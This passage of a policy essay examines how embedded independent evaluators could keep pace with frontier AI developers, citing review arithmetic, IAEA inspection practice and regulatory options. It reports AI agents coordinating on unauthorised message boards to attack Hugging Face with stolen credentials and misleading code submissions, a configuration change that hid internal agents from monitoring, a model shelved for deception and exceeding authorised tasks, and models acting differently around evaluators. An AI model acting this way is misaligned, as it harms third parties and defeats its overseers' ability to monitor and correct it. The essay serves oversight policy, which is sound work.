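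In practice, ten people would also be too few, because work arrives unevenly and the team cannot save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one. In the simplest textbook queue, where changes arrive at random and the whole team works on one at a time, a team of ten would fall further behind over time. With 11 people, a change would wait an average of about four and a half working days before review, and with 12 people, about two.

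The estimate of two material changes a day may be much too high, depending on what counts as material. If the developer made one every two working days, two and a half people could just about handle them. METR had the equivalent of that many staff on its recent study of Anthropic.

A team could also review changes in batches. If reviewing the combined effect of every 20 changes took 30 person-days instead of 100, three people could keep up. They would learn whether the current system has a problem, but not which change caused it. If a single change was responsible and the developer had kept the versions in between, the team could find it in about five tests by repeatedly halving the list. Batching seems a better use of time than reviewing versions that nobody uses any more, but a dangerous change could be in use for two weeks before the batch is complete.

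Most teams would probably first sort out which changes need a full review. If only 30% do, three people are enough. But over 80 working days, 112 of the 160 changes would then go ahead without a full review, and safety would depend on whether the 48 reviewed in full included the dangerous ones.

METR's first trial at Anthropic shows how hard this sorting can be. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start, made Anthropic's software mislabel the activity of internal agents, and the monitoring system then ignored it. METR called this weakness highly non-obvious to anyone who did not know the company's infrastructure. A person sorting changes by size would almost certainly have classed this one as trivial.

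Evaluators could check the developer's sorting by fully reviewing a random tenth of the changes that did not qualify, which would take less than one extra person. If the developer had wrongly sorted 20 changes, the evaluators would have about an 88% chance of catching at least one, enough to show that the sorting was faulty. However, any one dangerous change that was wrongly sorted would still have a 90% chance of escaping review.

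### How nuclear inspectors choose their deadlines

Whether 35 days is fast enough depends on how quickly a fault can do serious harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses similar reasoning to schedule its inspections. Its inspectors check that countries do not secretly divert nuclear material from civilian sites to make weapons. They want to detect a diversion before the country could turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency calls the time needed to make those parts the conversion time.

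The IAEA's 2001 glossary of safeguards terms gives these estimates, along with the detection goals that the agency used to set the frequency of inspections:

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides | One to three weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | One to three months | Three months |
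| Natural or low-enriched uranium | Three to 12 months | One year |

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They are calculated as if the country already has the secret factories it needs, has practised the process, and has built the rest of the bomb, so inspectors don't have to guess how far a weapons programme has got. The agency could accept longer goals for a country if it had concluded, after wider inspections, that the country had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

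Even so, the goals for inspection frequency did not always match the danger. A country could in theory convert plutonium metal for use in a weapon in 10 days, but inspections were monthly. The 10-day estimate excludes the time needed to transport the metal and assemble the weapon, but even with those steps, a country might finish before the next inspection. Monthly inspections were presumably a compromise between the danger and the cost of more frequent visits.

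The agency also states target detection rates for its checks. When inspectors plan how many items to measure, they aim for either a 90% or a 20% chance, depending on the check, of detecting that enough material for a bomb is missing. They normally keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. AI evaluators seldom have such figures for their own methods.

Since 2001 the IAEA has moved towards a separate plan for each country. According to its 2022 glossary, each plan depends on the country's nuclear facilities, how well the country cooperates and which paths it could take to a weapon. The glossary's conversion times are the same as in 2001.

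Seals help inspectors cover many sites. If the seal on a container is intact, an inspector can be fairly confident that nobody has opened the container since the last visit, and can spend the time elsewhere. In the early 2020s the IAEA regularly sent out about 275 inspectors to check more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, nearly five for each inspector. They verified about 27,900 seals in 2021.

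A developer could in effect seal a model by registering a cryptographic fingerprint of its parameters, which would no longer match if anyone altered them. This would stop the developer from secretly replacing the model that evaluators had examined. But while a broken seal at a nuclear store is a reason for suspicion, AI developers often change their models for legitimate reasons, so somebody would still have to find out whether each change mattered.

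### How quickly an AI fault could do harm

For AI, the equivalent of the conversion time would be the time between a fault appearing and the first serious harm. No agreed estimate exists, but the Hugging Face break-in gives some idea. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the timeline. On the evening of 8 July, an OpenAI agent set up the message board that the others would use to coordinate. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours. They began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, and the attack wound down on 12 July as many of the agents' runs ended.

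The danger time was therefore less than three days. The resident in the earlier example would have heard about the message board on 9 July and finished a five-day review on 14 July, two days after the attack had largely ended. An evaluator would have needed to stop the agents, or persuade someone at OpenAI to stop them, before investigating. For faults like this, automatic alarms and a quick way to shut agents down are more useful than a thorough review.

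But the underlying problem was older. Several researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Even counting from 31 May, this was 41 days before the attack. A resident with an average delay of 35.5 days could just have caught the problem in time, but a yearly auditor almost certainly could not have. This assumes the resident would have recognised the message boards as dangerous, which is much easier in hindsight.

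AI may need several deadlines, as nuclear materials do. An agent that is good at hacking and can reach the internet might do harm within hours, so only automatic monitoring is fast enough. A faulty scoring rule in training might take weeks to change a model's behaviour, and more weeks might pass before anyone relied on that model, so a resident could keep up. Misleading claims in a company's risk report may do damage over months, in which case a quarterly review could be adequate.

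Evaluators could also make pessimistic assumptions, as the IAEA does. For example, they could assume that an escaped agent already has an outside account and some computing power, instead of estimating how long it would take to get them. But each new AI model may be able to do harm faster than the last, whereas the physics of plutonium has not changed since 2001. Evaluators would therefore need to revise the deadlines regularly, probably each time they found a large jump in capabilities.

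### Few people can do this work

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who could evaluate a leading developer from inside, but the number is clearly small. Charnock and colleagues write that few organisations are qualified, and that embedded work may take their staff away from research and from testing models before release. They expect the number of qualified organisations to grow over time as demand increases.

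The existing organisations were already struggling before the companies promised them more access. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* reproduces a statement from May in which Beth Barnes, who founded and leads METR, wrote that METR and other independent groups felt "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. She said they had difficulty building tests fast enough, responding to all the developers' safety claims, and carrying out every assessment that companies and governments requested. Barnes has an interest in attracting money and staff to METR, but requests for embedded teams since then can only have added to these groups' work.

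The right mix of skills may be even harder to find than the right number of people. Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. This may be too strict, since an investigator can learn a lot by asking the right engineer. But a team of three would struggle to cover pretraining, reinforcement learning, security and monitoring, even if the arithmetic suggests that three people are enough.

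A permanent team has to compete with developers for staff. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes people who can test these models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource, and notes that this expertise is now concentrated in private companies. They propose scholarships in return for public service, which American intelligence agencies already use to compete with private pay. They also want developers to lend engineers to build shared testing tools. Scholarships would take years to produce experienced evaluators, so borrowed engineers and better pay are more realistic options for 2027.

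A well-funded nonprofit can offer good pay. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies. Its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* offers $402,048 to $578,583 a year to investigators who will work inside developers for up to several weeks at a time, probably with one to four colleagues. At the middle of that range, the ten people in the backlog example would cost about $4.9 million a year. That is a small sum for a leading developer, but it is between a third and a half of the annual budget of the US government's testing centre, and the team would cover only one company.

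The US government cannot fill the gap soon. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must start rebuilding its own expertise now.

### Can such a small field be independent?

People who understand these models well enough to evaluate them have often worked with or for the companies that build them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

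None of this shows that METR's findings were biased, and METR does not accept funding from the developers. AI companies and safety officials argue that former employees are well suited to the work. Excluding everyone with ties to the developers would leave even fewer candidates, so a larger team may have to accept more people with those ties.

Auditors who work on site can speed up a review by talking to staff, but that contact can also make them less independent. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants face the same risk, known as capture. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that Dario Amodei's proposal was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Chiodo shares this worry, but he also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none.

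Charnock and colleagues suggest that the embedded team's colleagues who do not work at the developer could review its findings from time to time. This seems sensible, but it takes more staff. Waiting periods before evaluators may join a competitor can also make staffing harder. Some senior US bank examiners cannot take paid work from a bank they examined for a year after leaving their agency, and a similar rule could put off applicants who expect to move between evaluators and developers.

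METR's investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They said this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### Who chooses what evaluators read

A small team can read only a fraction of a developer's records, and so far the developer has usually chosen which ones the team sees. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies or by outsiders they have selected. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year agreements that combine funding and access,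 so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI decided which dates and questions were within scope. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search tends to find agents that joined the attack and may miss those that read the message board but stayed away, so a reader of those transcripts could easily conclude that almost every agent had taken part.

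After the investigators noted in a draft report that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To check how complete the new set was, they picked 100 messages at random from the message board, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They could do this because the message board gave them a second record to compare with the transcripts. The check took fairly little effort and would work in many other investigations.

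The investigators also corrected misunderstandings on later visits. They had thought that "PHASEONE" was the name of a stage in the agents' plan, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent, and one of the main organisers. A permanent team could clear up such mistakes as they arose instead of waiting for another invitation.

### Can AI do the reading?

The investigators had to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each one. Reading them all would take about 72 person-years, but METR and Redwood Research had only three people on site for six days.

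They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large teams of other agents. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly the lowest salary METR advertised for a single investigator. METR believes the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

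The best reason to think that reviewers can keep up is that they can use AI too. If developers use it to make more changes, evaluators can use it to read more records, and both sides benefit when the models improve. AI agents can also rerun tests overnight and search years of logs for a newly noticed pattern. Some of the agents' findings are easy to check. If an agent reports that a model disabled its monitoring, the agent can cite the relevant passage in the transcript, and a person can read it in a few minutes.

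But the agents also made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, an AI reviewer did not make clear that an agent in the incident had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description. When the investigators asked a second AI reviewer about this, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

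METR thinks a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. The AI reviewers' analysis was shorter than the text they reviewed, but it still ran to well over a thousand pages. It was also often hard to follow and did not put the most important findings at the top, so the investigators could not check everything.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Using another company's model would reduce this risk, but OpenAI would probably not want to send an unreleased model's private reasoning to a competitor's servers.

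Better models should make fewer simple mistakes, but the models under review will improve as well. In an experiment, METR (2026) had one model watch another and flag whether it was secretly pursuing a second task. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. An evaluator with only a public model may therefore be at a disadvantage when examining a stronger internal one. Developers control access to better models, and METR already relies on several of them for access and free tokens.

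Models may also behave differently around evaluators. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models tended to be more cautious and reason at greater length when the person seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models' reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised the person. AI could read a large number of these conversations and still not find out how the model would have treated someone else.

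The backlog example gives a rough idea of how much AI might help. Suppose reviewers spend three of the five days in each review on reading and testing, and two on interviews and judgement. If AI makes the reading and testing ten times faster, a review takes 2.3 days, and the team needs about five people instead of ten. If somebody has to spend a day checking the AI's work, a review takes 3.3 days and the team needs seven people. If the developer also uses AI to make twice as many material changes, the team needs 14 people, compared with ten before anyone used AI.

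These numbers are invented, and a different split between reading and judgement would change the result. But AI is likely to help evaluators most when they look for a specific kind of misbehaviour and can check what it finds. It is likely to help less when they want to conclude that nothing is wrong, because no single passage can confirm that, so they have to trust that the AI missed nothing.

Evaluators could measure how much they can trust the AI reviewer. Before a review, they could plant 50 examples of known misbehaviour among the transcripts and count how many it finds. They could also read a random sample themselves. Reading 60 transcripts would probably reveal a common fault, such as cheating on tests in one run in 20, but not a rare one, such as trying to break into another company in one run in 10,000.

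## Triggers, hold points and limits on pace

When an evaluator finds a dangerous fault, somebody with authority over the model still has to act on it. Governments and developers could arrange this in four main ways. They could start a review whenever certain events occur, require an outsider's agreement before some steps, regulate a company's practices instead of its individual models, or limit how fast the models improve. A law could combine several of these.

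### Events that start a review

If events instead of dates trigger reviews, evaluators can spend their time on the changes most likely to matter. But someone has to choose the events in advance, and someone has to report them.

| Event | Who usually learns of it first | Main weakness as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A training run passes a set amount of computing power | The developer, before the run starts | Efficient training can produce a dangerous model below the limit |
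| A model shows a dangerous new capability | Whoever runs the test | The developer can avoid looking |
| Agents get a new tool or permission | The engineer who grants it | Most such changes are harmless, so reviewers may get too many |
| Agents do something forbidden | The developer's staff or monitoring system, or the victim | The harm may already have happened |

Reporting new permissions could be nearly automatic. The software that gives an agent internet access could notify evaluators at the same moment, so nobody would have to decide whether to report the change.

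Triggers based on incidents depend more on people noticing and reporting them. Some OpenAI researchers had noticed the agents' message boards by May 2026. If a rule had required an outside review whenever an unapproved channel between agents was found, evaluators could have come in weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Capability triggers seem the most direct, because dangerous capabilities are what people worry about. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that these triggers would give developers a reason not to investigate their own models. Outsiders could reduce this temptation by running the tests on a fixed schedule, but they would still need help from the developer's engineers, who usually know best how to get the most out of a model.

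### Computing power as a trigger

Lawmakers have often preferred computing power as the trigger. A developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it begins, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. The threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU's AI Act and 10<sup>26</sup> in California's SB 53.

The higher threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, now looks badly placed. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, added that some of these models had advanced the frontier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that this threshold alone could miss capable models, and that relying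 on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June. It expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors' because it believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, but the lower threshold may also become outdated. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third every year, 10<sup>25</sup> would be as outdated in about two years as 10<sup>26</sup> is now.

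The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, could still have used more than 10<sup>26</sup>. If they did, a law that covers a whole company because of one large training run would also cover Anthropic's smaller models, while a law that applies model by model would leave many of them out.

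In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued against compute thresholds, using OpenAI's o1-mini as an example. It could outperform many leading models in mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Such models also do better when given more computing power to answer a question, which a threshold based on training compute does not measure.

Even counting the computing power used to train a model is awkward, because it is unclear whether to include the power wasted when a run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier checkpoint, or the power another model used to write the training examples. Regulators could settle these questions, but companies would then have an incentive to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

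Computing power therefore seems more useful for choosing which companies to watch than for deciding which of their models to examine.

### Steps that wait for agreement

A trigger can start a review without stopping anything, whereas a hold point makes the developer wait for the result.

The best place for a hold point is probably before first internal deployment, because a hold just before public release comes too late to prevent incidents inside the company. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would require models to pass safety tests before deployment even if only the developer's own staff will use them. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under government supervision. Thomas wants a similar body for AI developers, with compulsory membership and more independent than industry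 members on its board.

Embedded evaluators know the model best, but letting them refuse permission would give a small private organisation power over a very large business. The developer would probably press that organisation for quick approvals, as meat companies have pressed for faster slaughter lines. Under Thomas's plan, the new body's enforcement staff would carry out the examination. A developer that disagreed could try to settle, then go through a formal hearing and appeal to the board, the supervising agency and finally a federal court. This is fair to the developer, but the appeals could take much longer than the useful life of a model. The law would have to specify whether the model stays on hold in the meantime.

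Developers need a way to appeal because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a developer puts one new model a month into internal use, and reviewers wrongly object to 5% of safe models. If all 12 models in a year are safe, the chance of at least one mistaken hold is about 46%.

The rules must also say what happens if the regulator doesn't respond in time. In the United States, a drug trial may begin if the FDA hasn't responded within 30 days, but a company may not sell a new drug until the agency approves it. Treating silence as consent is risky when qualified evaluators are scarce, because the most complicated models take longest to examine and would be the most likely to proceed unexamined. Treating silence as refusal would let an understaffed agency block a harmless model for months.

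A compromise might work better. Once the deadline passed, the developer could use the model with restrictions, such as no internet access and no training or monitoring of other models. The reviewers would still have time to finish, and the developer would get some benefit from the model.

In September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later.

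This shows that a developer can refuse to release a model despite commercial pressure. OpenAI could also act quickly because its own staff ran the tests and made the decision. But OpenAI also wrote the standard, interpreted the results and could have made an exception. Shelving a release does not by itself stop employees from using the model.

### Regulating the company

If developers change their models too often for anyone to review each version, regulators could focus on how the developers operate. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who objects to licensing models, set out this approach with Ketan Ramakrishnan before Ball joined the government. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

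Such a company might have to report regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it might have to disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or more dangerous, whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new way of using an old one. This would avoid much of the difficulty of deciding what counts as a material change, although the company would still have to judge which decisions were major.

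Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug seldom becomes riskier because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. Similarly, an AI developer might fail to protect a training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also have one model that is a very capable agent and a weaker one that can explain how to make biological weapons. Separate reviews could miss the danger of using them together.

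A developer could try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with such tricks in banking and labour law, and an attempt would be fairly obvious because very few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. Smaller developers are a harder problem, because a company that spends far less than $1 billion might build something dangerous if training becomes much cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer.

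Good practices can also produce a bad model. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026, the day after news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company presumably used similar procedures for both models but considered only Sol fit for release, and someone had to test them to tell the difference. The FDA similarly learned from its trial with makers of medical software that appraising a company could not replace all reviews of its products.

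Ball and Ramakrishnan propose keeping rules about models as part of a wider system. Under such a system, an embedded team might spend most of its time on training practices, permissions and monitoring, while still testing any model the company is about to rely on heavily.

### A cap on Boeing's production

A regulator can also slow a whole company down until its safety work catches up. After the door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the aircraft at 38 a month. The cap stayed at that level for almost 21 months, until October 2025, when the FAA raised it to 42 after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines.

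For much of that time, Boeing was building fewer than 38 planes a month anyway because of a strike and quality problems. The cap still gave the company a reason to improve, since it could not exceed that rate until it had satisfied the FAA.

The FAA had some advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Aircraft are easy to count, and an airline cannot fly a new one without an airworthiness certificate. Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, had years of orders to fill, so Boeing's customers could not easily switch. A company that buys access to an AI model can often change suppliers much more quickly.

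### What could an AI speed limit measure?

Counting releases would be a poor way to limit AI development, because a developer could release fewer models and make each improvement larger. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests perplexity as a measure for pretraining.

To measure perplexity, researchers give a pretrained model text it has not seen and record how much probability it assigns to each token that comes next. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Better predictions give a lower log-perplexity.

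Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

They may not have long to agree. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Lowering log-perplexity from 0.70 to 0.68 would take a developer about 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

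Perplexity also leaves out a great deal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's own figures in response, but notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity would have barely accounted for most of the company's progress in between.

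Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the perplexity per token. Davidmanheim warns that comparing the scores directly would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Regulators could start by tracking each developer's models over time, but setting one limit for all developers would require a measure that is comparable across them.

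A different approach would limit the computing power that a developer uses for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model:

research progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>

If AI quadruples a company's research labour and the company also quadruples its computing power for experiments, progress becomes four times as fast. If computing power stays fixed, progress becomes only about 2.1 times as fast (4<sup>0.55</sup> ≈ 2.1). A cap on computing power for experiments could therefore remove much of the speed-up without restricting how researchers use AI.

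Tadepalli thinks growth in research computing explains more of Anthropic's recent acceleration than METR's estimate suggests. Tadepalli's argument relies partly on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, whereas METR saw some of the company's internal figures and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The cap could still work even if METR is right about the past. Someone would have to check which computing power goes to research, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes this among the things embedded evaluators will monitor.

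### Anthropic's waiting period

Amodei prefers to limit how quickly each model can help build the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Anthropic has begun applying some of these measures to itself. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

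The difference matters to evaluators. METR's first three-week trial at Anthropic would not have fit within 14 days, but 60 days would have been enough for it and for the six-week trial Transluce has begun at OpenAI.

A long wait would also slow development more. Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and a 14-day wait would take up a sixth of that interval. With a 90-day wait, a new model could not help with development until its successor was already out, so it would contribute only to the generation after that.

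A waiting period that ends automatically is weaker than a hold point. If evaluators found a serious problem on day 59 of a 60-day wait, they would need someone to extend it.

### Rivals at home and abroad

If a developer with a three-month lead waits 60 days, its lead shrinks to about a month if its rivals continue but stays the same if they wait too. For this reason, a developer might support a legal limit that it would not adopt alone, and outsiders should be wary when the leading company proposes one.

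In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, particularly when Anthropic is winning the race. Karpf notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern did not lead him to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He also questions Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, since bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

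Anthropic's voluntary measures may not have been very expensive. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced them, according to Parekh, but one morning's trading is weak evidence.

A wider agreement among competitors to slow down may break laws against collusion, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from those laws. Congress would still have to act to make the rules binding.

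So far the White House has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and technology executives signed an accord that includes independent audits. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a 10-person oversight board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

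Other countries might not slow down. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. An international agreement could reduce this danger, but some proposals depend on monitoring large computing centres. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that developers can train frontier models with less computing power than most people thought, which would make smaller, unmonitored centres more important. backslashN calls this really bad news for such agreements.

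Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes limiting pace as choosing how fast to go based on how well institutions can cope, so a limit need not mean a pause. But he thinks no one yet knows what this approach would mean in practice, and fears that policymakers will choose a flawed version in a hurry if nobody works out a better one first.

### Government by phone call

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, also proposes using embedded evaluators before Congress passes a law. The government would secure permanent access for them at every leading developer. They would investigate incidents, monitor safety practices and communicate directly with officials. He wants independent organisations to do this because the government lacks the expertise and because putting officials inside private companies would be too intrusive. Independent evaluators could also work with whichever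 department ends up in charge of AI.

Leicht says that embedding evaluators only makes other action possible. The evaluators would have little authority of their own, so the government would still have to decide each time whether to ask for information, demand a change or stop something.

Until there is a law, Leicht would let the White House do this informally. If an evaluator reported a problem, an official such as Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, could phone the company and ask it to act. He expects developers to comply because they do not want a fight with the government, especially while trying to sell shares. He calls this objectionable but thinks it may be the only option available in time.

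A phone call could be faster than a hearing. The Hugging Face attack lasted less than two days, so even an excellent appeals process would not have helped while it was under way. But for a phone call to help, someone would have had to notice the attack, know whom to call and reach them on a weekend.

The informality is also the main problem. A company may not know what standard it has to meet, and a competitor may get gentler treatment because its chief executive is on better terms with the president. Courts can't easily review an unwritten request. The suspension of Fable 5 had some of these faults even though it began with formal export controls. Thomas notes that the government lifted the restrictions through informal negotiations, and he thinks a proper regulator should replace such improvised intervention.

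Employees may stop talking to evaluators if they think anything they say could lead to a call from the White House. An administration that wants AI companies to grow quickly could also ignore the evaluators' warnings without having to explain why.

Some safeguards would not need a new law. The White House could put every request in writing, with a reason and a date when it expires unless officials renew it. It could also publish the requests later, with trade secrets removed. Leicht would prefer legislation, but doubts that a divided government will pass any soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, but that the White House may not be receptive.
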